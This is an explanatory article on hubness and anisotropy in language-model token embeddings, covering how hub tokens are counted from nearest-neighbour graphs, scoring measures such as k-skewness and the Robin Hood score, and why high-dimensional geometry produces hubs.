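# Hubness and anisotropy in token embeddings, and what hub counts say about degenerate representations

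## What are token embeddings, and what are hubs and anisotropy?

Language models process text in short pieces called tokens. A token embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model stores for one token in its vocabulary. Training sets these numbers, and related tokens tend to end up with similar vectors. Researchers can therefore treat the vocabulary as points in a space of several hundred or several thousand dimensions and study which points are close together.

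Token embeddings often show two irregularities, hubness and anisotropy. Hubness means that a few tokens are near neighbours of very many others. Anisotropy means that the vectors are spread unevenly across directions, often with most of them pointing roughly the same way. Researchers have connected both with representation degeneration, a loss of usable distinctions between token vectors. Hubs are easy to count, so the count could serve as a test for degeneration, but judging that test requires knowing what the vectors are for and how to compare them.

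### Tokens and vocabularies

Before a model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with an ID number. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small units and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces into longer ones, following a fixed list of rules learned beforehand from sample text. A common word such as "the" becomes a single token, while a rare surname may remain split into four or five. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) counts 50,257 entries in the vocabulary of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. More recent vocabularies are several times larger. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists 151,643 entries for Qwen-3 and 262,144 for Gemma-3.

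Some entries do not come from the merge rules. Developers add special tokens by hand to mark structure, such as the start of a text, the padding that brings short inputs up to a common length, or a masked position that the model has to fill in. They also reserve placeholder tokens so that they can assign them a use later without changing the tokenizer. Llama 3 has 128,000 ordinary entries and 256 special ones. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a vocabulary of 201,088 entries that includes tokens for the company's chat format.

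Some words occur far more often than others. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. The law is named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, although *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) traces it to a 1916 publication by Estoup. If a vocabulary of 100,000 entries followed the law exactly, its top ten entries would make up 24% of all text and its top 2,500 about 70%, while the last entry would appear less than once in a million tokens. Real counts are close to these figures. The ten most common words account for over 20% of a Wikipedia sample in *Frequency-Ordered Tokenization for Better Text Compression* (2026). Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language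 Model Pre-training*, found that the top 2,500 words cover 74.4% of one large collection of web text and 75.5% of another.

Bigger vocabularies make token frequencies more uneven. Chung and Kim compared tokenizers with 24,000 to 196,000 entries and found that the smallest already gave nearly all common words their own token, so the additional entries were mostly rare pieces. They also trained a small model with each vocabulary. Between the smallest vocabulary and the largest, the average loss (a measure of prediction error) fell by about 0.1 on the 2,500 most frequent words but rose from 11.2 to 13.4 on the 20,000 rarest. Overall loss still fell, because rare words hardly affect the total.

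Rare tokens affect the geometry because a nearest-neighbour analysis of a vocabulary typically counts each entry once, however seldom it occurs. Tokens that make up a tiny share of the text can therefore make up most of the points being analysed.

### From a token to a prediction

A model stores its token embeddings in an embedding matrix, a table with V rows and d columns, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and d is the number of values in each embedding. The model begins processing text by looking up the row for each input token. A token's row is the same wherever it occurs, so "bank" has the same embedding in a text about rivers as in one about loans.

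The layers of the model then combine these vectors with information from the surrounding text to compute a new vector at each position, called a hidden state. The hidden state depends on the context, so "bank" gets different hidden states in different sentences. Some papers use the term only for the output of the last layer, but here it means the vector at any layer.

To predict the next token, the model compares the last hidden state with a second table, the unembedding matrix, which holds one output vector per token. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. That gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Write h for the hidden state and uᵢ for the output vector of token i. The probability of token i is then

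p(i) = exp(uᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · h),

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities come out at 67%, 24% and 9%. Only differences between scores matter. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give exactly the same probabilities, because the common factor cancels.

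Many models use one table for both jobs, a practice known as weight tying. This saves V × d numbers, a large saving in a small model. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, calculate that the two separate tables of Pythia-70M, a research model with 70 million parameters, hold 73% of its parameters. In the version with 2.8 billion parameters, the share is 9%. Tying tends to be more common in smaller models. The Qwen3 family ties its tables up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion upwards, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 among the models that tie and DeepSeek-V3 among those that do not. Tying may not reduce accuracy in small models. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Onóna*, trained a model of 142 million parameters with a tied table and a variant with two separate tables.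 The variant finished slightly worse, though each was trained only once.

A tied table serves as both the input and output table, but its output role seems to shape it more. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of the same one-billion-parameter model, using the linear transformation that best mapped one table onto another. After this alignment, the tied table had an average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of 0.72 with the untied model's output table, but only 0.53 with its input table. The two versions had trained on somewhat different data, so tying is not the only difference between them. But Lopardo and colleagues also trained a tied model themselves and tracked its gradients, the corrections that training applies to each number. In the first thousand steps, about 70% of the gradient signal reaching the shared table came from its output role. Multiplying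 the input role's gradients by five lowered the table's similarity to the untied output table, as expected, but only from 0.384 to 0.369.

A result about hubs in a tied table is therefore probably in large part a result about output vectors. It may not hold for the embedding matrix of a model that has separate input and output vectors.

### Three ways to compare two vectors

"Near" depends on the measure. Take a = (3, 4) and b = (8, 6).

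Their dot product is 3 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 48. It grows with the length of either vector and with how closely their directions match, so doubling b would double it.

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by both their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. The length of a is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the length of b is 10, so the cosine is 48 / (5 × 10) = 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle, and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

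Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two points, √((8 − 3)² + (6 − 4)²) = √29, or about 5.39. Here a smaller number means a closer pair.

The choice of measure can change which vectors count as neighbours. Suppose we add a third vector, c = (1, 3). By Euclidean distance, c is the nearest neighbour of a, at 2.24. But b is nearest both by cosine (0.96 against 0.95 for c) and by dot product (48 against 15). Scaling every vector to length 1 first removes the disagreement. The squared distance between two such vectors equals 2 minus twice their cosine, so distance and cosine rank all neighbours alike.

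A model uses only some of these measures. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, point out that next-token prediction uses the dot products between a hidden state and the output vectors. Researchers rank vocabulary tokens by their distance from one another afterwards, for their own purposes. A strange neighbour in such a ranking is a problem for the researcher, but may not be one for the model.

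### Hubness, anisotropy and degeneration

Hubness is a property of neighbour lists. If we list each token's ten nearest neighbours, a hub appears in far more than ten of the lists, while many tokens appear in few or none. Anisotropy is a property of the whole set of embeddings, and a common sign of it is a high average cosine between random pairs of embeddings.

Gao, He and colleagues (2019) introduced the third term, "degeneration", in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They found that almost all pairs of word vectors in a translation model with tied embedding tables had a positive cosine, and that the vectors lay in a narrow cone. They argued that this limits how well a model can distinguish words. Later writers have also used "degeneration" for other kinds of lost distinctions.

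### Reading a vector through its neighbours

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside a model, depend on neighbour lists because a person can't interpret a vector of several thousand numbers but may be able to interpret five words. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) show that two popular tools work the same way. Each scores a vector against every vector in a reference table, keeps the few with the highest scores, and lists their tokens. One tool uses cosine similarity and the embedding matrix. The other, the logit lens, uses the dot product and the unembedding matrix, which amounts to running the model's final prediction step early.

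Much of this work now concerns models that accept images. Such a model converts each image patch into a vector the same size as a token embedding, and the tokens nearest that vector serve as a caption for the patch. The captions are sometimes gibberish, which can happen for two different reasons.

A patch vector's nearest token may be meaningless because the vector itself carries little useful information. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found two groups of patch vectors that barely changed from one image to the next, and whose nearest tokens were the fragments "igh" and "jav". When they deleted both groups from the input of the image model LLaVA-1.5, its average score on a set of benchmarks went from 52.7 to 52.8.

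Alternatively, the neighbour list may be at fault. Krojer and colleagues built a third tool, which compares patch vectors with stored hidden states from about three million image captions instead of with fixed token vectors. It worked well for most models, but for three of them the share of patches that an AI judge rated interpretable dropped sharply at some layers. The judge's ratings agreed substantially with those of human annotators. In an update of November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced the drops to hubs, a few stored vectors that had become the nearest neighbours of most patches, whatever the picture showed. They then rescaled each dimension by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. The hubs disappeared, and roughly 50 to 80% of patches were interpretable at every layer, so the patches had contained readable content even at the layers where the share had dropped.

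Anisotropy also distorts the lists by making cosines hard to interpret. The vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. Add (0, 10) to both and the cosine rises to 0.98, although the distance between them is still 2. So when embeddings have a strong shared direction, a cosine of 0.9 may not mean that two tokens are related. Subtracting the average vector undoes the effect. The rescaling that removed the hubs in *LatentLens* also subtracts an average, so it would have removed a shared direction too. Its success therefore does not show how much of the trouble came from the hubs and how much from the shared direction.

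An earlier case shows that a strange nearest neighbour can be hard to interpret. In *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) sorted the token embeddings of a GPT model into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each, expecting a word that summed up the cluster. They kept finding the same few odd strings across runs, including the internet usernames " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". These tokens usually did not belong to the cluster whose centre they were nearest to. Many of them were unusually close to the average of all 50,257 token vectors. Rumbelow and Watkins had first suspected that the tokens had the shortest vectors of all, but this was wrong.

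One reader of the post thought the pattern looked like ordinary hubness, which occurs in many kinds of high-dimensional data, including data used in music retrieval. Another attributed it to training, because GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output, and a token that is never the correct next token gets its vector almost entirely from updates that lower its score. Both explanations could be true, but only the second makes the odd tokens evidence about how the model learned.

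## How are hub tokens found by counting incoming edges?

To find hubs, researchers usually treat the neighbour lists as a graph in which each token is a point and each list entry is an arrow.

### From neighbour lists to in-degrees

The researcher picks a table (the embedding or the unembedding matrix), a measure of closeness, and a number k, often 5 or 10. For each token, the computer compares its vector with every other vector in the table, keeps the k closest, and draws an arrow to each of them. This gives the k-nearest-neighbour graph. The last step is to count the arrows that arrive at each token. That count is the token's in-degree, which Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, define in a way that amounts to:

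N_k(x) = the number of points y, other than x itself, that have x among their k nearest neighbours.

*Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010), which traced hubness to high dimension in general, calls a point's number of incoming edges its k-occurrence.

Every token has exactly k outgoing edges, so the outgoing count can't distinguish one token from another. With n tokens there are k × n edges in total, so the mean number of incoming edges, or in-degree, is also k, whether the table is trained or random. Only the distribution around that mean can differ. Because the total is fixed, every extra edge to a hub leaves one fewer for the other tokens, which is why tables with strong hubs have many antihubs, tokens with an in-degree of zero.

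Five points on a cross are enough to produce a hub. One point sits at the centre and the other four sit on the arms, at slightly different distances. With Euclidean distance and k = 1, the result is:

| Point | Position | Nearest neighbour | Distance | In-degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | (0, 0) | East | 1.0 | 4 |
| East | (1, 0) | Centre | 1.0 | 1 |
| North | (0, 1.1) | Centre | 1.1 | 0 |
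| West | (−1.2, 0) | Centre | 1.2 | 0 |
| South | (0, −1.3) | Centre | 1.3 | 0 |

The two closest arm points, East and North, are 1.49 apart, farther than any arm point is from the centre. All four arm points therefore have an edge to the centre, but the centre has an edge to only one of them. If the arms were exactly equal, all four points would be equally near the centre and the software would have to pick one.

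### Scores for hubness

A vocabulary has far too many in-degrees to read one by one, so researchers reduce them to a single number. The most common is k-skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is:

k-skewness = (1/n) Σₓ ((N_k(x) − k) / σ)³,

where σ is the standard deviation of the in-degrees. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and magnifies the large ones. A symmetric distribution scores 0, and a few points far above the mean push the score up. In the cross, the deviations from the mean of 1 are 3, 0, −1, −1 and −1. Their squares average 2.4, so σ is 1.55. Their cubes average 4.8, and 4.8 / 1.55³ is about 1.29.

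The Robin Hood score comes from research on income inequality. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, give it as

H = Σₓ |N_k(x) − k| / (2k(n − 1)).

For the cross this is (3 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / (2 × 4) = 0.75. The score is easier to interpret than skewness. According to *Hubness analysis*, part of the documentation for the software package scikit-hubness, a score of 0.56 means that 56% of all places in the neighbour lists would have to be reassigned to give every point the same in-degree. In the cross, three of the five arrows would have to move, which is 60% rather than 75%. The difference comes from the n − 1 in the formula and is negligible when n is the size of a vocabulary.

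The antihub share is simply the number of points with N_k(x) = 0, divided by n. It is 60% for the cross.

Identifying individual hubs requires a threshold, and there is no agreed one. Nielsen and colleagues set k to 10 and count a point as a hub if its in-degree is at least 100, ten times the mean. By default, scikit-hubness counts any point with an in-degree above 2k, which at k = 10 means 21 or more. The centre of the cross is a hub under the scikit-hubness rule but can't meet the stricter one, because there are only four other points. The package also reports the share of all places in the neighbour lists that hubs occupy, which is more informative than the number of hubs. Nielsen and colleagues' figures for Pythia's output vectors under Euclidean distance imply that 219 hubs fill about two thirds of these places in a vocabulary of roughly 50,000.

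These scores can move in opposite directions. Nielsen and Hansen computed vectors for whole texts and applied mutual proximity, a correction that makes neighbour relations more symmetric. On one model, the Robin Hood score fell from 0.35 to 0.20, while k-skewness rose from 8.79 to 20.98. The correction had evened out most of the in-degrees but left some very large hubs, which skewed the distribution more because the other in-degrees now varied less.

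Nielsen and colleagues measured k-skewness in the output vectors of Meta's OPT-6.7B. It rose from 133.76 with Euclidean distance to 187.67 after they scaled every vector to length 1, which suggests worse hubness, even though the largest in-degree fell from 49,567 to 17,868. Nearly all of the 187.67 comes from the one token with that largest in-degree. The score is also close to its ceiling, which is roughly √n for a vocabulary of n tokens, or about 224 for 50,000 tokens and 358 for 128,000. So k-skewness is a poor way to compare models with vocabularies of different sizes, and a bad score may come from one token.

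### Choices that change the answer

The choice of measure probably matters most. If we switch the cross to cosine similarity, its hub disappears, because the centre has length zero and so has no direction to compare. In *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, Quemy (2026) counted 128 zero-length rows in the embedding matrix of GLM-4.7.

Rows that are merely short are more common, and they have a large effect on which neighbours are nearest by Euclidean distance. Two vectors of length 10 at a right angle, which is roughly how unrelated vectors lie in high dimensions, are 14.1 apart. A vector of length 1 at a right angle to both is only about 10.05 from each, so it is closer to them than they are to each other. In the embedding matrix of Qwen3.8-27B, Quemy found that the nearest neighbour of 99.7% of the other rows was among the shortest tenth. Scaling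 all rows to length 1 removes this effect and can remove nearly all the hubs. For the output vectors of OLMo-7B, an open research model, Nielsen and colleagues counted 182 hubs before scaling and 2 after, and k-skewness fell from 48.49 to 2.87. In Pythia the number of hubs barely changed, from 219 to 213, although the largest in-degree fell from 7,010 to 480. A hub count therefore means very little unless the distance measure is stated.

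Setting k = 2 in the cross, with the same points, changes the in-degrees to 4, 3, 3, 0 and 0. The Robin Hood score falls to 0.50 and k-skewness turns slightly negative, at −0.26. Two neighbours are half of the other points here, which is why k should stay very small compared with n. Within that range, the choice of k seems to matter less. Radovanović and colleagues saw similar patterns at other values of k, and Nielsen and colleagues report the same from informal checks.

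So far the arrows have started and ended at the same set of tokens, but the two sets can differ. In Nielsen and colleagues' study of next-token prediction, arrows run from each of 50,000 text snippets to the k tokens with the highest predicted probability of coming next. The mean in-degree is then k times the number of snippets divided by the vocabulary size. This is still about 10 for Pythia, but 3.9 for Llama 3, which has 128,256 tokens. An in-degree threshold of 100 is therefore much stricter for Llama 3, where it is about 26 times the mean, than for Pythia, where it is about 10 times the mean.

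One also has to decide which rows of the embedding table to include. Developers often make the table longer than the vocabulary, and the surplus rows correspond to no token. Quemy found between 27 and 411 of these rows in different sizes of Pythia, and 271 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Leaving them in adds candidate neighbours for the real tokens.

Identical vectors distort hub counts because they tie as neighbours. Nielsen and Hansen used a text collection with 268 documents that were empty or held only blank space. Of these, 252 had an in-degree of zero and 10 had an in-degree above 100. We would expect this if the blank documents all got the same vector and the software, when searching for ten neighbours, kept returning the same ten of the tied documents. A more extreme case occurred when Nielsen and colleagues compared text snippets through a softmax. In OPT and Llama 3, nine snippets appeared in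 practically all of the 50,000 neighbour lists. Each snippet's probability was close to 1 for itself and close to 0 for all others, so the others probably tied, and the same nine filled the places left after the snippet itself. Breaking ties at random would prevent such artefacts. Quemy instead left out rows whose nearest neighbour was at distance zero.

The nearest-neighbor search can be exact or approximate. An exact search compares all pairs, which takes about five billion comparisons for a vocabulary of 100,000. Approximate methods compare far fewer pairs, but they may fail where hubs are common. In *NN-Descent on High-Dimensional Data*, Bratić, Houle and colleagues (2018) found that NN-Descent, a popular approximate method, gives good results only when the data vary along few independent directions, and they linked its errors to hubs. There is little reason to risk such errors with token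 tables, since Quemy ran exact searches on tables of up to 262,144 rows.

### Graphs with a similarity threshold

Some researchers build a different graph from the same vectors by linking every pair of tokens whose similarity exceeds a chosen cutoff. The links have no direction, and a token can have any number of them, including none. A token's degree is the number of other tokens within a fixed range, so it measures how crowded the space around that token is.

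If 500 tokens have nearly identical vectors, far from everything else, each has 499 links in a threshold graph and looks like a major hub. In a nearest-neighbour graph with k = 10, all their arrows stay inside the group, so they receive an average of 10 arrows from one another, which is also the average for the whole graph. An isolated token has no links in a threshold graph, but in a nearest-neighbour graph it still has k outgoing arrows, however far away its neighbours are. Such arrows can make a token a hub even though nothing is close to it.

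Perozzi, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2014), in *Inducing Language Networks from Continuous Space Word Representations*, compared nearest-neighbour and threshold graphs of the 20,000 most frequent words in two older sets of word vectors. With k = 6, the nearest-neighbour graph connected almost all words, while the threshold graph stayed in many pieces until the cutoff was very loose. They preferred nearest neighbours, partly because the best cutoff differed between sets of vectors. But they then dropped the edge directions, merging incoming and outgoing edges and making the graph unsuitable for counting hubs.

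Choosing a cutoff is still difficult with current models. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) linked tokens by the cosine between their input embeddings in six open models. At a cutoff of 0.4, over 99% of the tokens of gpt-oss-20B were connected to one another, while the similarities in the Llama and Qwen models were much lower. Hu therefore set a separate cutoff for each model, near the point where tokens have one link on average. A direction shared by all vectors raises every cosine, which adds many links to a threshold graph but none to a nearest-neighbour graph.

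Hu found very uneven degrees in the threshold graphs of all six models. Radovanović and colleagues state that hubness does not occur in threshold graphs, which is true if hubness means that points compete for a limited number of places in neighbour lists, because a threshold graph has no such limit. Between 26 and 42% of the links in Hu's graphs joined tokens that differ only in capital letters or surrounding spaces, such as "The" and " the", so degree here partly measures how many spellings of a string the tokenizer stores.

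### Comparison data

A k-skewness of 30 is hard to interpret without knowing the typical value for a table with no learned structure. Researchers therefore generate artificial tables with the same number of rows and columns and repeat the count with the same measure and k.

The simplest random table is an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction. Every number in it is drawn independently from the same bell curve. It preserves only the size of the original table, not the average vector, the differences between dimensions, the correlations or the clusters. It can still have strong hubs because of the geometry of high dimensions. With 10,000 points, k = 5 and Euclidean distance, Radovanović and colleagues measured a k-skewness of 0.118 in 3 dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100. With cosine similarity, they saw no hubs in such data. When Nielsen and Hansen scaled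 Gaussian points to length 1, the highest k-skewness in their test fell from 11.62 to 0.37. A k-skewness of 5 would therefore be striking with cosine similarity but unremarkable with Euclidean distance.

A closer match is a Gaussian with the model's own mean and covariance. The covariance is a d × d matrix of how much each dimension varies and how each pair of dimensions varies together. To draw a row, one finds a matrix L with LLᵀ equal to the covariance, multiplies L by a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and adds the mean. The artificial table has the model's shared direction and dominant dimensions, up to sampling error. It lacks clusters, near-duplicates and unusual individual rows, and its rows don't correspond to particular tokens.

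Hu made such a table for each of the six models and found that the threshold graphs had a similar tail of very high degrees. The mean and covariance are therefore enough to explain the tail. Training still plays a part, because it produced the mean and covariance. If a model's vectors are shifted in a shared direction, the matched Gaussian has the same fault. The matched Gaussians did not reproduce how the real graphs break up. The largest connected group held 2 to 13% of the tokens in the real models and 17 to 55% in the matched Gaussians.

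The remaining method separately shuffles the values within each column of the real table, so a token's first number may come from "river" and its second from a closing bracket. Each dimension keeps the same values, including extreme ones, so the average vector does not change. Shuffling removes the correlations between dimensions, along with the clusters. After shuffling, the largest group in Hu's graphs grew to between 36% and 83% of the tokens.

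Shuffling often increases hubness. Real data tend to vary along far fewer independent directions than they have dimensions, and shuffling removes that restriction. Radovanović and colleagues shuffled 50 data sets and found that k-skewness rose considerably in most of the high-dimensional ones. In one with 216 dimensions, which varied along only about eight, it rose from 0.826 to 5.493. In a collection of film reviews, it fell from 8.796 to 7.247. So a trained embedding table with lower k-skewness than its shuffled version may still have many hubs.

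Shuffling also breaks up most short rows, since a row is short only if nearly all its numbers are small. The matched Gaussian isn't expected to produce many short rows either. Under Euclidean distance, a trained table can therefore show more hubness than both comparisons just because it has some short rows. Repeating the count with all rows scaled to length 1 shows whether short rows explain the difference.

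### The procedure in pseudocode

```
input: table E, measure, k
remove surplus rows; for cosine, also remove zero rows
n = number of rows left
count[x] = 0 for every row x

for each row q:
    compare q with every other row       # never with itself
    nearest = the k closest rows         # break ties at random
    for each x in nearest:
        count[x] = count[x] + 1

check that sum(count) = k * n

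dev           = count - k
k_skewness    = mean(dev^3) / mean(dev^2)^1.5
robin_hood    = sum(|dev|) / (2 * k * (n - 1))
antihub_share = (number of rows with count = 0) / n
hubs          = rows with count >= 10 * k

repeat with comparison tables of the same size
```

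## Why do hubs appear in high-dimensional data?

The random isotropic Gaussian tables in the last section had no learned structure, yet in high dimensions they had strong hubs under Euclidean distance. A hub in an embedding matrix may therefore result from geometry alone. Points near the middle of a data set are closer to the other points on average, and in a high-dimensional space very many points can share one nearest neighbour.

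### Evidence from fifty data sets

The 50 real data sets that Radovanović and colleagues shuffled were standard machine-learning benchmarks, gene-expression measurements, and texts stored as word counts. They had between 3 and 100,000 dimensions. Before shuffling, most had positive k-skewness at k = 10.

Across the 50 sets, k-skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions and 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the fewest features needed to preserve all the distances between points. Points on a flat sheet have an intrinsic dimension of 2 even if each point is stored as a thousand numbers. One set of ovarian cancer measurements had 15,154 dimensions but an intrinsic dimension of about 10, and its k-skewness was only 0.76. A text collection with 20,000 dimensions and an intrinsic dimension of about 161 had a k-skewness of 3.98.

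Radovanović and colleagues also compressed several data sets with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. The k-skewness hardly changed until only a small percentage of the features was left, then dropped suddenly. In random uniform data, where every dimension carries independent information, it fell steadily from the start. The number of columns in an embedding matrix therefore predicts hubness poorly.

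The hubs were usually central points. In Gaussian data with k = 5, the rank correlation between a point's in-degree and its distance from the mean was −0.05 in 3 dimensions and −0.88 in 20. Real data often form clusters, and there the hubs tended to lie near the centre of a cluster. In a set of handwritten digits with 216 features, the correlation was −0.11 for distance from the overall mean and −0.69 for distance from the nearest cluster centre. The second correlation is somewhat inflated because Radovanović and colleagues chose the number of clusters that made it strongest.

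### Why central points are closer to everything

A short calculation shows why the mean matters. Let c be the mean of the data, x one of the points, and q any point that might have x as a neighbour. Then

‖x − q‖² = ‖x − c‖² + ‖q − c‖² − 2(x − c) · (q − c).

Now average over all q in the data. The last term vanishes, because the differences q − c average to zero. This leaves

average of ‖x − q‖² = ‖x − c‖² + s²,

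where s² is the average squared distance of the data from their own mean. Since s² is the same for every x, a point's average squared distance to the data depends only on how far it is from the mean.

The five-point cross from the last section confirms this. Its mean is (−0.04, −0.04) and s² is 1.065. The centre point's squared distance from the mean is 0.003, so its average squared distance to the five points (counting itself, at zero) should be 0.003 + 1.065 = 1.068. For the East point, it should be 1.083 + 1.065 = 2.148. Averaging the squared distances directly gives the same two numbers.

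Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2016), in *Flattening the Density Gradient for Eliminating Spatial Centrality to Reduce Hubness*, prove that points nearer the mean are closer to the data on average, and note that this holds for any distribution. It also holds in any number of dimensions, including three, where Gaussian data have no hubs, so it can't fully explain why hubs appear. A neighbour list contains only the few closest points, and being close on average does not guarantee a point a place in it.

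### Low dimensions limit the in-degree

In low dimensions, no point can be the nearest neighbour of many others. Suppose that k = 1 and that two points in the plane, y and z, both have x as their nearest neighbour. Then y and z are at least as far from each other as either is from x. The side between them is therefore the longest in the triangle, or tied for longest, so the angle at x is at least 60°. Since a full turn is 360°, at most six such points fit around x, or five if no distances are tied. The centre of the cross, with an in-degree of 4, was close to this limit.

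A point on a line can be the nearest neighbour of at most two other points. In three dimensions the limit is twelve. With ties allowed, the limit equals the kissing number, which is the maximum number of equal balls that can touch a ball of the same size without overlapping. It is 240 in 8 dimensions and 196,560 in 24, which is already more than the number of tokens in Qwen-3's vocabulary. Exact values are unknown for most dimensions, but known bounds grow exponentially, and the limits are higher when k-nearest-neighbour lists use k above 1. In a space of several hundred dimensions, one token could be the nearest neighbour of every other token in the vocabulary.

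High dimension only makes this possible, as Radovanović and colleagues point out. Whether hubs actually form depends on how the points are distributed.

### How a central point enters many lists

Gaussian data show what happens once the limit is out of the way. Suppose that every coordinate of every point is an independent standard Gaussian number, so that the mean lies at the origin. The squared distance between a query q and a candidate neighbour x is

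‖x − q‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖x‖² − 2x · q.

For a given query, ‖q‖² is the same for all candidates and can't affect their order. Two terms remain:

- ‖x‖², the candidate's squared distance from the mean, which has a variance of 2d, where d is the number of dimensions;
- −2x · q, which depends on how well the candidate's direction matches the query's. Its variance is 4‖q‖², or about 4d for a typical query.

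The two terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The candidate's own norm accounts for 2d / (2d + 4d), or one third, of the variance in squared distance. The d cancels, so this share doesn't depend on the dimension. A small norm brings a candidate closer to every query, whereas its match with the query has to be good separately for each list.

In three dimensions, this advantage makes little difference. Among 10,000 points, the five nearest to a query are usually very close to it, and a central candidate can be that close only to queries that are themselves central. In 100 dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are far away. The average squared distance from a typical query is 200, and a candidate must be within about 128 to be among the five nearest. A candidate with the typical squared norm of 100 qualifies only if its cosine with the query is at least 0.36. If its squared norm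 is 72, which is two standard deviations below the average, a cosine of 0.26 is enough. Random cosines in 100 dimensions have a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the typical candidate should appear in about one of the 10,000 nearest-neighbour lists, and the more central one in nearly fifty.

Deleting the hubs does not solve the problem. As Salvy and colleagues note, the next most central points then take their place.

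### Gaussian data with and without a centre

If differences in distance from the mean cause hubs, making the distances equal should remove the hubs. Nielsen and Hansen tested this with 10,000 Gaussian points, k = 10 and Euclidean distance. They measured hubness in 3, 20 and 768 dimensions, before and after scaling every point to length 1. The text embeddings in their study also have 768 dimensions.

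| Dimensions | k-skewness, unscaled | k-skewness, length 1 | Robin Hood score, unscaled | Robin Hood score, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 2.32 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 768 | 11.62 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.12 |

Even in 768 dimensions, scaling all points to length 1 removes nearly all the hubness without reducing the number of dimensions. It works so well because a standard Gaussian is the same in every direction, so the scaled points are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, where no position is more central than any other.

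The test depends on the data being centred at the origin. When Nielsen and Hansen drew the Gaussian points around a different mean, the skew remained after scaling and disappeared only if they subtracted the mean first. Learned vectors can be unevenly spread over the sphere even after centring. Scaling therefore doesn't always remove hubs, and as the last section showed, it left nearly all of them in place in Pythia's output vectors.

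### Distance concentration

Explanations of hubness often start from distance concentration, the tendency of distances in high dimensions to become nearly equal relative to their size. For standard Gaussian points in d dimensions, the average distance from the mean grows like √d, while the standard deviation of that distance stays near 0.71. In 100 dimensions, the distances are therefore about 10 ± 0.7, a relative spread of 7%. In 10,000 dimensions, they are about 100 ± 0.7, a relative spread of 0.7%.

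A neighbour list depends on the order of the distances, which doesn't change when they all grow by the same amount, so the list need not be arbitrary even when all distances are nearly equal. Radovanović and colleagues compared a point at the expected distance from the mean with a point two standard deviations closer. They proved that, beyond some number of dimensions, the gap between the two points' average distances to the rest of the data keeps growing as dimensions are added. The gap approaches 1, while the distances from a typical point to all the others have a standard deviation of about 0.87. The central point's advantage is therefore as large as the ordinary variation between distances, even though both are small compared with the distances themselves. The theorem concerns average distances, and Radovanović and colleagues left a formal link to k-skewness for later work.

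They call concentration and hubness related but distinct. Nielsen and colleagues describe concentration as the typical cause of nuisance hubs, which are near many points for geometric reasons but resemble few of them in meaning. Nielsen and Hansen's Gaussian data show that concentration is not enough to produce hubs. In 768 dimensions, the distances between pairs of unscaled points have a relative spread of about 2.6%. Scaling the points to length 1 reduces the spread to 1.8%. The scaled points are therefore more concentrated, yet they are the ones with almost no hubs.

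### Is the cause dimension or density?

Radovanović and colleagues presented hubness as an inherent property of high-dimensional data under widely used assumptions. Low, Borgelt and colleagues disputed this in *The Hubness Phenomenon: Fact or Artifact?* (2013). According to Feldbauer and Flexer's summary in *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces* (2018), they argued that hubs come from density gradients, or differences in how densely the data are packed. A point on such a gradient tends to find its nearest neighbours on the denser side, so incoming edges accumulate where the density is high.

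Boundaries have the same effect. Points spread evenly through a cube have no density gradient inside it, but the density drops to zero at the faces, and a point near a face can have neighbours only further in. In a unit square, 19% of the area lies within 0.05 of an edge, while in a 100-dimensional unit cube, more than 99.99% of the volume lies within 0.05 of a face. On this view, high dimension matters largely because it puts nearly every point near a boundary.

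For a Gaussian, the density account and the remark by Radovanović and colleagues that hubs lie in sparsely populated regions are both right. Density per unit of volume is highest at the mean, but in high dimensions there is so little volume near the mean that almost no points fall there. Among 10,000 points from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the average distance from the mean is about 10, and even the closest point is typically about 7.5 away. Most points lie in a thin shell around the average distance, and the hubs are the few on its inner side.

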